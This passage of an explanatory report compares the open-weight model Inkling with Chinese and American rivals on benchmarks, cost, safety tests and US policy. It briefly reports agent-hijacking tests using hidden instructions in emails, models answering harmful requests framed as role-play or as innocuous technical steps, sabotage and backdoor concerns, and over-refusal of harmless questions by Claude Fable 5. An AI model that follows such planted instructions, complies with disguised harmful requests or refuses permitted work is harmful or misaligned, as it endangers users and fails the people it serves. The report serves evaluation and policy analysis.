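Some published scores have since changed. Inkling's MCP Atlas score was 74.1% in the launch announcement and is 76.0% in a later copy of Thinking Machines Lab's model card. Its rivals' scores stayed the same, so its lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro grew from 0.9 to 2.8 points. On GDPval-AA, GLM-5.2's rating fell from 1524 in June to 1514 in the July results, and V4 Pro's fell from 1328 to 1307, presumably because newer models had joined the comparisons.

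Raschka treats the launch results as a snapshot and warns that small gaps between such different set-ups are hard to interpret. Inkling and V4 Pro are only 0.2 points apart on Terminal-Bench and 1.1 apart on SWE-Bench Pro, so it is safer to treat them as level on both. The warning doesn't account for GLM-5.2's lead over Inkling. Its 19-point lead on Terminal-Bench is much larger than any effect the harness had on its score, and an outside tester measured its ten-point lead on the index.

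All of Thinking Machines' headline scores also come from one effort setting, 0.99, which is close to the maximum. Hugging Face describes 0.7 as medium and thought it a good compromise in its small trial. A business that ran Inkling at medium effort to save money would presumably get lower scores on hard tasks, but the main results don't show how much lower.

For three tests, Thinking Machines charted scores against tokens used, which is more informative than scores alone. On Terminal-Bench, Inkling matched Nemotron 3 Ultra's performance with a third of the tokens. Raschka finds this useful but points out that it doesn't show which model runs faster. Testing that would require serving both on the same hardware, with the same compression and number of simultaneous users.

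### Factual reliability

Inkling's factual recall was strong for an open model, but it guessed too often. On *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis's test of factual questions from many fields, models lose points for wrong answers but not for answering "I don't know". Inkling answered 40% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 63%.

Artificial Analysis calculates the 63% rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals to guess, so it isn't the share of all Inkling's answers that were false. Out of every 100 questions, Inkling got 40 right, gave wrong answers to about 38 (63% of the other 60), and declined or was partly right on the remaining 22. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives about +2, which is Inkling's overall score on the test.

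GLM-5.2 answered 25.1% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 28.1%. Out of 100 questions, it got about 25 right and 21 wrong and mostly declined the rest, for an overall score of +4. When the models gave a full answer, Inkling was right 51% of the time and GLM-5.2 was right 54% of the time, so the gap in their hallucination rates comes mainly from how often each model tried to answer.

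Users who check every answer get more from Inkling, which gives 15 more correct answers per hundred questions than GLM-5.2. It also gives 17 more false ones, so users who don't check would be safer with GLM-5.2. The two effects nearly cancel in the Intelligence Index because it gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding made-up answers.

Kimi K2.6 did a little better than either, at +6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse, at −10, because it almost never declined to answer when it lacked the information. Nemotron 3 Ultra scored −1. The closed models scored much higher, with GPT-5.6 Sol at +22 and Claude Fable 5 at +40.

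The 63% figure is awkward for Thinking Machines, which had trained Inkling to answer short factual questions only when it was likely to be right. The training may have helped, but the company published no before-and-after comparison, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better at declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong.

Inkling did better on another kind of calibration, forecasting real events. Thinking Machines trained it on many questions about the world with known outcomes, rewarding it for realistic probabilities. On ForecastBench, without web search, it scored 61.1, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and above GPT-5.5 (59.1) and Kimi K2.6 (58.1). The margin of error is under a point for each model, so Inkling's lead over Kimi looks real.

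Prophet Arena, a second forecasting test, uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while always saying 50% scores 0.25. Inkling scored 0.1617, better than Kimi's 0.1675 and slightly worse than GPT-5.5's 0.1598. Inkling's results on both forecasting tests come from a slightly different version than the one the company released.

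Thinking Machines reports that, on Cognition's test of censored subjects, Inkling showed "strong patterns of censorship non-compliance", meaning it tended to answer. The announcement gives no score, so it is impossible to say how Inkling compared with GLM-5.2 or Kimi.

### Safety tests

The main safety comparison uses FORTRESS, which has two parts. One tests whether a model refuses requests for help with weapons and violence, and the other tests whether it answers harmless questions that look similar.

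| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.0% | 98.5% |

Inkling had the best score of any open model on harmful requests, as Thinking Machines says, though Nemotron 3 Ultra was only 0.4 points behind. Inkling led the Chinese models by more, beating GLM-5.2 by nearly 7 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 42. It was also less likely than GLM-5.2 or Nemotron to refuse a harmless question. Fable 5 was overcautious, with the best score on harmful requests but by far the worst on harmless ones.

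A second test, StrongREJECT, uses blatantly harmful requests. Every model in the comparison scored 98% or more, so it can't tell them apart.

These numbers matter most to a company that wants to offer the model to customers unmodified. They are little help in judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing. To account for this, Thinking Machines tested versions of Inkling with refusals suppressed, measuring the model's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also tested for deception and sabotage, and judged Inkling well below the best public models in that area.

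The company concluded that Inkling posed no material risk "beyond what's already available in the open-weight ecosystem". It published no figures for these tests and did not name the outside testers, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust. The conclusion is believable because GLM-5.2 was more capable on most tests and already free to download. But the standard depends on what other labs have released. Each new open model raises the baseline for judging the next one's risk, and in July 2026 Chinese labs were mostly setting that baseline.

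Thinking Machines admits that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or worded indirectly. The company recommends that businesses screen inputs and outputs with a separate filter such as Meta's Llama Guard.

### What a task cost

Inkling wrote fewer tokens than most of its open rivals. It averaged 25,000 output tokens per task on the Intelligence Index, compared with 43,000 for GLM-5.2, 38,000 for Kimi K2.6 and 37,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On Tinker, output cost $4.68 per million tokens, so the output for an average task cost

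25,000 × $4.68 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.117, or 11.7 cents.

Z.ai and most other hosts charged $4.40 per million tokens for GLM-5.2's output, so the 43,000 tokens it used per task cost 18.9 cents. Inkling's output cost about 38% less per task, even though its price per token was slightly higher. GLM-5.2's output would have cost less than Inkling's only at a price below about $2.72 per million tokens.

Prices at other hosts give a similar result. LLM Reference, a directory of model prices, listed Inkling at $4.05 on Baseten in launch week, which comes to 10.1 cents. The hosting company Doubleword charged $4.00 for a compressed version of Inkling in July, and its later price list has GLM-5.2 at $3.00. These prices work out to 10.0 cents for Inkling and 12.9 cents for GLM-5.2, a smaller saving of about 22%.

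The $4.68 price applied only to tasks that fit within 64,000 tokens of context. For tasks that needed up to 256,000, Tinker charged $9.36, which doubled the output cost to 23.4 cents and made Inkling more expensive than GLM-5.2. Thinking Machines was advertising a temporary 50% discount, and it is unclear whether the listed prices already included it. If they did, Inkling at its normal Tinker price would have cost more than GLM-5.2 even for short tasks.

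The sum above also leaves out input, the text that the model reads, which was the larger part of the bill. Artificial Analysis put GLM-5.2's total cost at about 46 cents per task, of which output accounts for 19 cents and input for around 27. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so input costs add up even though hosts charge less for text they have recently processed. This may have particularly affected Inkling. In a test of office work that Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 22 July, it took more steps per task than most models and made only about one tool call for every two steps.

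Tinker charged more than Z.ai for input, at $1.87 per million tokens against $1.40, and $0.374 against $0.26 for recently processed text. If Inkling had processed as much input as GLM-5.2, that input would have cost 36 to 39 cents and the whole task 48 to 51 cents, slightly more than with GLM-5.2. At Baseten's input price of $1.00 per million tokens, the total would probably have been lower than GLM-5.2's. Whether Inkling's shorter output saved a customer money therefore depended on the host and the amount of input.

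GLM-5.2 was also one of the more expensive Chinese models to use. In the June tests, MiniMax M3 scored 44 on the index, three points higher than Inkling. It averaged 24,000 output tokens per task, slightly fewer than Inkling, and cost 18 cents per task including input. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also scored 44, cost about five cents for an entire task, less than half of what Inkling's output alone cost on Tinker.

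## Kimi K3 and the US dispute over Chinese models, July and August 2026

On 16 July 2026, the day after Inkling came out, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Inkling had trailed the best Chinese open-weight model by ten points on the Intelligence Index, and K3 widened the gap to 16. K3 also came close enough to the best closed American models that some officials in Washington revived plans to restrict Chinese ones. Such restrictions could bring Inkling customers despite its lower scores.

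### Size, licence and price

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Inkling, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. It uses 104 billion of them per token, compared with Inkling's 41 billion, so each token takes about two and a half times as much computation. It handles up to a million tokens at once and accepts text, images and video. Moonshot doesn't list audio as an input.

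Moonshot offered K3 through its own service from 16 July but did not release the weights for download until 27 July. GLM-5.2 remained the strongest model with public weights until then. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the K3 files take up 1.56 terabytes. Inkling's full version is larger, at 1.95 terabytes, because Moonshot trained K3 to work with four-bit weights. The eight B300 chips that run full-size Inkling should therefore also hold K3. Inkling's four-bit version needs well under half as much memory as K3.

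Moonshot tightened its licence for K3. Its licence for the K2 models only required very large commercial products to display the Kimi name. Under the K3 licence, a company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. An ordinary business can still run K3 on its own servers. The tighter licence fits Helen Toner's argument that labs have less reason to give models away as they catch up. Seven providers offered K3 on OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's price.

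Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The output price was more than three times what most hosts charged for GLM-5.2. *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Bank of America analysts called K3's price the highest yet for a Chinese model, though still half that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* cites Artificial Analysis figures that put the cost of a whole task at $0.95 for K3, $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model. GPT-5.5 had cost $0.99 per task in June, so K3 was much cheaper only than the latest closed models.

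### How K3 changed the comparison

K3 scored 57.1 on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, ranking fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. On the same version, Inkling scored 41, GLM-5.2 51, Claude Opus 4.8 56 and Claude Fable 5 60. The table combines Moonshot's results with Thinking Machines' published results for Inkling.

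| Test | Inkling | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 29.7% | 40.1% | 43.5% | 44.5% | 53.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8% | 82.7% | 88.3% | 88.8% | 88.0% |
| GDPval-AA (a rating) | 1238 | 1510 | 1686 | 1736 | 1747 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 23.7% | 26.8% | 33.4% | 33.0% | 26.8% |
| MMMU Pro | 73.5% | – | 81.6% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
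| CharXiv | 78.1% | – | 84.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |

K3 beat Inkling on all six tests, usually by a wide margin. On GDPval-AA, the office-work test, K3's 448-point lead implies that an AI judge would prefer its work about 93% of the time. K3 also scored higher than Sol on two tests and than Fable 5 on three, but four of those five wins were by less than a point.

Moonshot ran most of the coding tests in its own harness, which could have raised K3's scores. On DeepSWE, K3 was also tested in a neutral harness, and the two scores are almost the same (67.5 and 67.3). A bigger problem is that requests to Fable 5 sometimes go to a fallback model. This happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of long coding jobs, and Moonshot acknowledges that it may have lowered Fable's score. K3's seven-point lead on that test is therefore weak evidence that it is better than Fable at long coding jobs.

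Inkling could read images, which GLM-5.2 could not, but K3 read them better than Inkling and was far stronger at everything else in the table. Inkling still had audio support, lower hardware requirements, fewer restrictions on hosting companies and an American developer.

### Breakthrough or overreaction

Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the testing site Arena, said K3 "may be the single biggest release of the year" and that open Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. K3 had just become the first open model to top Arena's ranking for building web pages. The tech analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one that followed DeepSeek's release in early 2025. He thought K3 could help parts of the AI industry but threaten Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue.

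K3 scored highest at web pages but not overall, so "surpassing" was too strong. But Moorhead's objection doesn't resolve the commercial worry, which never depended on K3 being the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes an unnamed investor who expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian compared running a top model on routine jobs to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods". The Axios article also presents Inkling and NVIDIA's Nemotron as American attempts to fight back, though K3 had outscored them by 16 and 19 points.

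### What the administration discussed

The White House was considering action before K3 appeared. On 14 July an unnamed senior official left the door open to an executive order on open models and China, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). Many of the ideas were older still. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four that officials had considered in 2025:

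- The Commerce Department could add Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning that discouraged American firms from using Chinese models.
- An executive order could let American companies host those models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could use its powers over domestic supply chains to target the models.

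Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, security hawks had more influence, and K3 gave them a new argument. One source told Axios not to expect an outright ban. The approach was instead "slower and more durable" and relied on procurement rules, the threat of the Entity List and public pressure on companies.

The Entity List restricts what Americans may sell or send to a listed company, which is different from downloading a file the company has already published. Z.ai is on the list, yet NVIDIA and several other firms openly hosted its GLM-5.2 model. Listing Moonshot would probably have discouraged use of K3 mainly by frightening corporate lawyers and making it hard for large hosts to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. Tom's Hardware points out that downloadable weights could make an outright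 ban nearly impossible to enforce.

In late July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying American models and suggested it had evaded export controls on NVIDIA chips, TechCentral.ie reports. The Commerce Department was formally investigating Chinese firms' use of those chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot hadn't disclosed what hardware it used for K3. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (*Lawfare*, 2026), Uren wrote that the administration "seems certain" to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. Uren also noted that Beijing was considering its own export limits, which could cut foreigners off from Chinese weights without any American action.

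The White House took a softer line in its framework for reviewing powerful models, completed in early August. Companies can voluntarily submit closed models before release, and the framework does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said limits on Chinese models were a separate fight over access and procurement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

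### The distillation accusations

American labs and officials argue that Chinese labs caught up partly by distilling closed American models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities". Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, but objects to competitors using it to acquire another lab's abilities quickly and cheaply.

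On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA backed the accusation and named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since late 2024 (MeriTalk). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

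Beijing calls the claim "groundless". Another defence, which some American companies share, is that everyone does it, but this conflates two practices. Cursor and Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had given away. The House committees that investigated the subject say Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to access models whose makers forbid such use.

How much distillation contributed to K3 is harder to establish, since the number of tokens taken doesn't show what a lab learned from them. Some of the best evidence came later, when American labs made distillation harder. By October Anthropic had stopped users from editing a conversation's history to draw out Claude's reasoning and added a system to detect bulk extraction. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its measures cut the reasoning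 outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%.

In November Z.ai missed its planned date for a new flagship, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that is right, Z.ai had been relying significantly on American models. But the claim comes from one anonymous source and concerns a single delay, and in the same week Z.ai released GLM-5.4, an improved model built on an existing one.

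### The open letter

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The first signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir, and Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, shared the letter in his first post on X. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* noted that the three biggest companies missing, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from restrictions. OpenAI and Google both signed later, which weakened that reading. By 2 August, the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

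Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models lower costs, spread the gains from AI and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It concedes that a developer can't recall released weights, but says defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. It also asks policymakers not to treat ordinary distillation as theft and to deal with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" through narrower laws and contracts.

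The letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still favor a ban on Chinese models, as long as American open models stayed legal. But the letter came out during a dispute about Chinese models, and some signatories openly opposed a ban. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Forlini that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and said Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices.

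Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that he opposed banning open models and considered such a ban protectionist and ineffective. He wanted limits on chip exports, action against distillation, and safety tests for both open and closed models. He rejected the letter's claim about security and thought broad access was at least as likely to give the advantage to attackers as to defenders.

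Forlini doubted everyone's motives. NVIDIA sells chips to whoever runs open models, Replit buys AI and wants low prices, and OpenAI had reason to fear any precedent for government control over which models companies may sell. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they do make the length of the list weak evidence of whether a ban would be good policy.

Reflection AI and Arcee, two startups that could expect to gain customers from a ban on Chinese models, signed. So did Together AI, Fireworks, Modal, Databricks and Baseten, the companies that hosted Inkling at launch. Thinking Machines isn't on the list that Microsoft published in August. The company may not have got round to signing, but its absence is consistent with how little it said about China when it launched Inkling.

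### What government tests found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests Chinese models for the US government. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. It also warned that their security shortcomings and censorship could pose risks to developers, consumers and national security.

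CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, is that summer's most detailed study of a leading Chinese model. The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on their own servers, so the results describe the model rather than Z.ai's service. They combined scores from many tests into one estimate of ability, using a statistical method that accounts for each task's difficulty.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. A private test suggested that public benchmarks had made it look better than it was. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by about six points (75.3 against 81.0) on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public set of software repairs, but by 36 points (41.7 against 78.0) on PortBench, a test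 CAISI wrote and keeps secret, in which models translate working programs into another programming language.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document for an AI agent to follow. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 also held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed American ones, against attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it. These results are much better than a buyer would expect from the general warnings about Chinese models.

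The results on misuse were worse. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when asked to build an attack as a series of technical steps with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. As CAISI notes, anyone who runs an open model can remove its refusals, so these tests show only how easily a person could misuse the model just by asking.

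CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a narrower study of K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test gave each model 41 real flaws in the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser and measured how far it got in turning them into working attacks. The other was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

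| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws turned into full control (of 41) | – | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks (of 10 attempts) | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, while K3's own safeguards didn't interfere. K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking up to that point, and it could take over a small, badly defended network once it was inside. The simulated network had no one defending it, so it was easier to attack than a real one. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness. That would make sense if American models refused to supply the hacking answers that Moonshot needed to copy.

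Chinese models soon narrowed the gap in hacking ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In September an American lab found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

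Neither 2026 study covered censorship. Tests of this kind also can't rule out a hidden backdoor, since a model that behaves well on every prompt testers try could still misbehave on another. For a bank that fears sabotage, a good score is therefore some reassurance but not proof. This applies to any model whose training the bank can't inspect, including Inkling.

### What took effect

Almost none of the measures officials discussed in July had become binding by early December, and the main exception concerned chips.

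| Measure | Date | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on distillation from three agencies | 8 September | Advice to American AI companies | Published, not binding |
| China FIREWALL Act | 1 October | Federal agencies' use of Chinese models, and software built on them | A bill in mid-October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Autumn | Defense Department use of Chinese models and their derivatives | A proposal in mid-October |
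| Commerce rule on AI chips | 19 November | Sales of American chips to overseas data centres | In force |

The September warning concerned theft from American labs and did not include the advice against using Chinese models that officials had considered a year before. That month Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou writes that, as of mid-October, Commerce had put no company on the Entity List over distillation.

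The chip rule stops Chinese companies from using overseas data centres to get round American export limits. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. American companies can keep using K3 as before, but the rule could matter more than a ban would have, because it affects the models Chinese labs make next. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

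On 20 November, two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms that use Chinese models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative".

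### Would restrictions have helped Inkling?

Zimubang had argued that Inkling could sell on compliance alone. That argument became more important after K3, which gave customers who could use any open model even less reason to pick Inkling for its scores. Inkling would still rank first among the few open models available to customers who couldn't use Chinese ones.

But a ban wouldn't send every Kimi user to Inkling. Someone who had chosen K3 because it was nearly as good as Claude would probably pay for Claude, which is why Axios thought a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Inkling was most likely to gain companies that needed to hold the weights themselves, and it would have to compete for them with NVIDIA, Google, Arcee and later entrants.

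The Senate proposal could even have excluded Inkling from Defense Department use. According to Zhou, it would bar the department from using models "substantially derived" from those of listed companies, and it includes distillation as one way to derive a model. Moonshot is on the list, and Inkling's post-training began partly with answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Thinking Machines says that step was small, so "substantially" probably wouldn't apply. A defence contractor would still want a lawyer's opinion, and some might choose Nemotron instead if its training data didn't raise a similar question.

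No ban was in force in 2026, so the argument was never properly tested. Fear of future rules may have won Inkling some customers, since companies that sell to the government have reason to switch early. But four months after Inkling came out, the House committees found that the United States still lacked a competitive open-weight alternative "at the price and performance the market demands".

That finding also supports the case that restrictions would hurt American developers. Inkling costs an estimated 50 cents per task on Tinker, so a company leaving MiniMax M3 would pay nearly three times as much for a slightly weaker model, and one leaving DeepSeek V4 Pro would pay about ten times as much. The committees themselves acknowledge in their July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive ability, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House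 Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

The committees respond that dependence gets more expensive the longer it lasts. They have a point about tracing, because companies can rename and modify a model until nobody remembers where it came from. Their comparison with Huawei is weaker on cost, because a company that runs Kimi through a hosting service can often switch models by changing its software, though one that has fine-tuned Kimi heavily would have months of work to redo. A ban on American use would also do little about hacking, the danger that alarmed officials most, since criminals abroad could still download the weights.

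A broad ban therefore looks likely to hurt American developers more than it helps them, at least until a domestic model comes closer to the Chinese ones on price and ability. A rule limited to defence and other sensitive government work would hurt them much less, and would still give American open models some guaranteed customers. Business groups were worried about wider restrictions, and on 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

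## Later American releases and the gap with China in December 2026

By the time two House committees complained in November about the lack of a competitive American open-weight model, American companies had announced at least eight open-weight models since Inkling. One of them replaced Inkling at the top of the American ranking on 15 October, three months after Inkling's release. Thinking Machines then released a second generation that came much closer to the Chinese models.

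### Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small on 30 July. It scored 40 on the Intelligence Index, one point below Inkling, with only 276 billion parameters. The company's announcement, *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026), describes the two models' performance as comparable.

The small model was better at several kinds of reasoning. In Artificial Analysis' tests, it answered 32% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam correctly, against 30% for Inkling, and solved 8% of research physics problems, against 5%. It also did slightly better on scientific coding and office work. The two tied at 55% on the command-line test, where Thinking Machines' own figures had put Inkling 11 points ahead. Inkling had scored 63.8% in Thinking Machines' harness, so its score fell nearly nine points under an outside tester, while GLM-5.2's had fallen less than five.

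Inkling's advantage over Inkling-Small was mainly in factual recall. It answered 40% of the factual questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, compared with 31% for Inkling-Small. It was also better at the banking cases (24% against 15%). A model stores facts in its weights, so one with more parameters can usually hold more of them. Reasoning seems to depend more on how a lab trains the model, and Thinking Machines says it had improved its training data and methods by the time it trained Inkling-Small. In hindsight, Inkling seems to have been much larger than its training could make use of.

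This was awkward for anyone who had just set up hardware for Inkling, which needs two servers with eight H200 chips each. Inkling-Small takes up about 552 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one. It was also competitive with Chinese models of its size. DeepSeek V4 Flash, with 284 billion parameters, also scored 40 but used nearly twice as many output tokens per task.

### Meta's return to open weights

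On 10 August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, its first open-weight model since Llama 4. It has 30 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. At four bits per parameter, it takes up about 18 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good laptop. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence instead of a Meta licence. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model scored 35, against 14 for Llama 4 Maverick.

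Muse Glimmer scored six points below Inkling, a good result for a model about a thirtieth the size. But it was poor at office work, with a rating below the human baseline, and it had a hallucination rate of 82%. By 17 August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which is almost the same size, had already overtaken it with a score of 52. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing", since it was one point behind GLM-5.2, which is nearly 30 times larger. Qwen 3.8 27B also scored well above Inkling, at about a thirty-sixth of the size.

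A year after writing that Meta would need to be careful about what it released, Mark Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay with Muse Glimmer. He argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI, and that American open models were critical to challenging DeepSeek and Moonshot. Fortune (2026) presented the release in those terms, so Meta had taken over the role of American challenger less than four weeks after Inkling. Meta also said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its flagship at the time.

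That was a much more serious promise because Muse Spark 1.2 scored 57 in August, about the same as Kimi K3 in July and 16 points more than Inkling.

NVIDIA released a small model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, on 11 August. It scored 24, the same as gpt-oss-120b, with about a quarter of the size, according to Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA has just released the first Nemotron 3.5 model* (2026). Inkling kept its lead among American open-weight models through the summer, mostly because the new models were small and Meta hadn't yet released its large one.

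### Beam, and the end of Inkling's lead

Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, unveiled Beam on 5 October. *Fortune* presented Beam as an American challenger to Chinese open-weight models, as it had presented Inkling in July, and Forlini named Thinking Machines as the Western company most like Reflection. But Reflection had far more money behind it, with a $25 billion valuation and a $6.3 billion deal with SpaceX for computing power.

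Reflection said that Beam scored about as well as GLM-5.2 in the company's own tests, and that it was three to four times as efficient as other Western open models. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had been the leading open-weight model in June, but it was almost four months old by the time Reflection made this claim, and Z.ai had replaced it with GLM-5.3. Still, GLM-5.2 had beaten Inkling by ten points in July, so a model that matched it would have been the new American leader.

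Artificial Analysis' ranking doesn't support this. On 15 October NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Artificial Analysis (2026) called it "now the leading US open weight model", with a score of 26. By then the index had changed again. An undated listing, Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, gives Inkling 25 on an intermediate version of the index, probably the one used for NVIDIA's model. If so, NVIDIA's model scored one point higher than Inkling, and Beam either scored less than 26 or wasn't in the ranking.

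Super VL has about 125 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as Inkling. NVIDIA (2026) aimed it at business agents that must read documents, check them against other sources and follow company policy. Unlike Nemotron 3 Ultra, it can interpret images, so Inkling lost another of its advantages over American rivals.

Super VL probably led for less than a day. Also on 15 October, Meta kept its August promise and released Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear that this is Muse Spark 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives it 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, so it is close to Inkling in size and running cost. It led Inkling by 16 points on the August version of the index, so Meta was very likely right to call it the most capable US open-weight model to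 date. The safest date for Inkling's loss of first place is therefore 15 October, when Nemotron 3.5 Super VL passed it narrowly and Muse Spark Open passed it by a wide margin. If Reflection's tests were sound, Beam had already passed Inkling on 5 October.

Meta says Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The weights would need about 1,630 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so Meta must be referring to a version compressed to roughly one byte per parameter or less. The licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Meta says only that its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, so companies again had to review a custom licence.

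Meta was also giving away a model it had already improved on. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 by early September and had a stronger family, Muse Wonder, by October. This fits Helen Toner's argument about why labs publish, because a lab gives up less by releasing a model when it has a better one to sell.

### Inkling 2 Small

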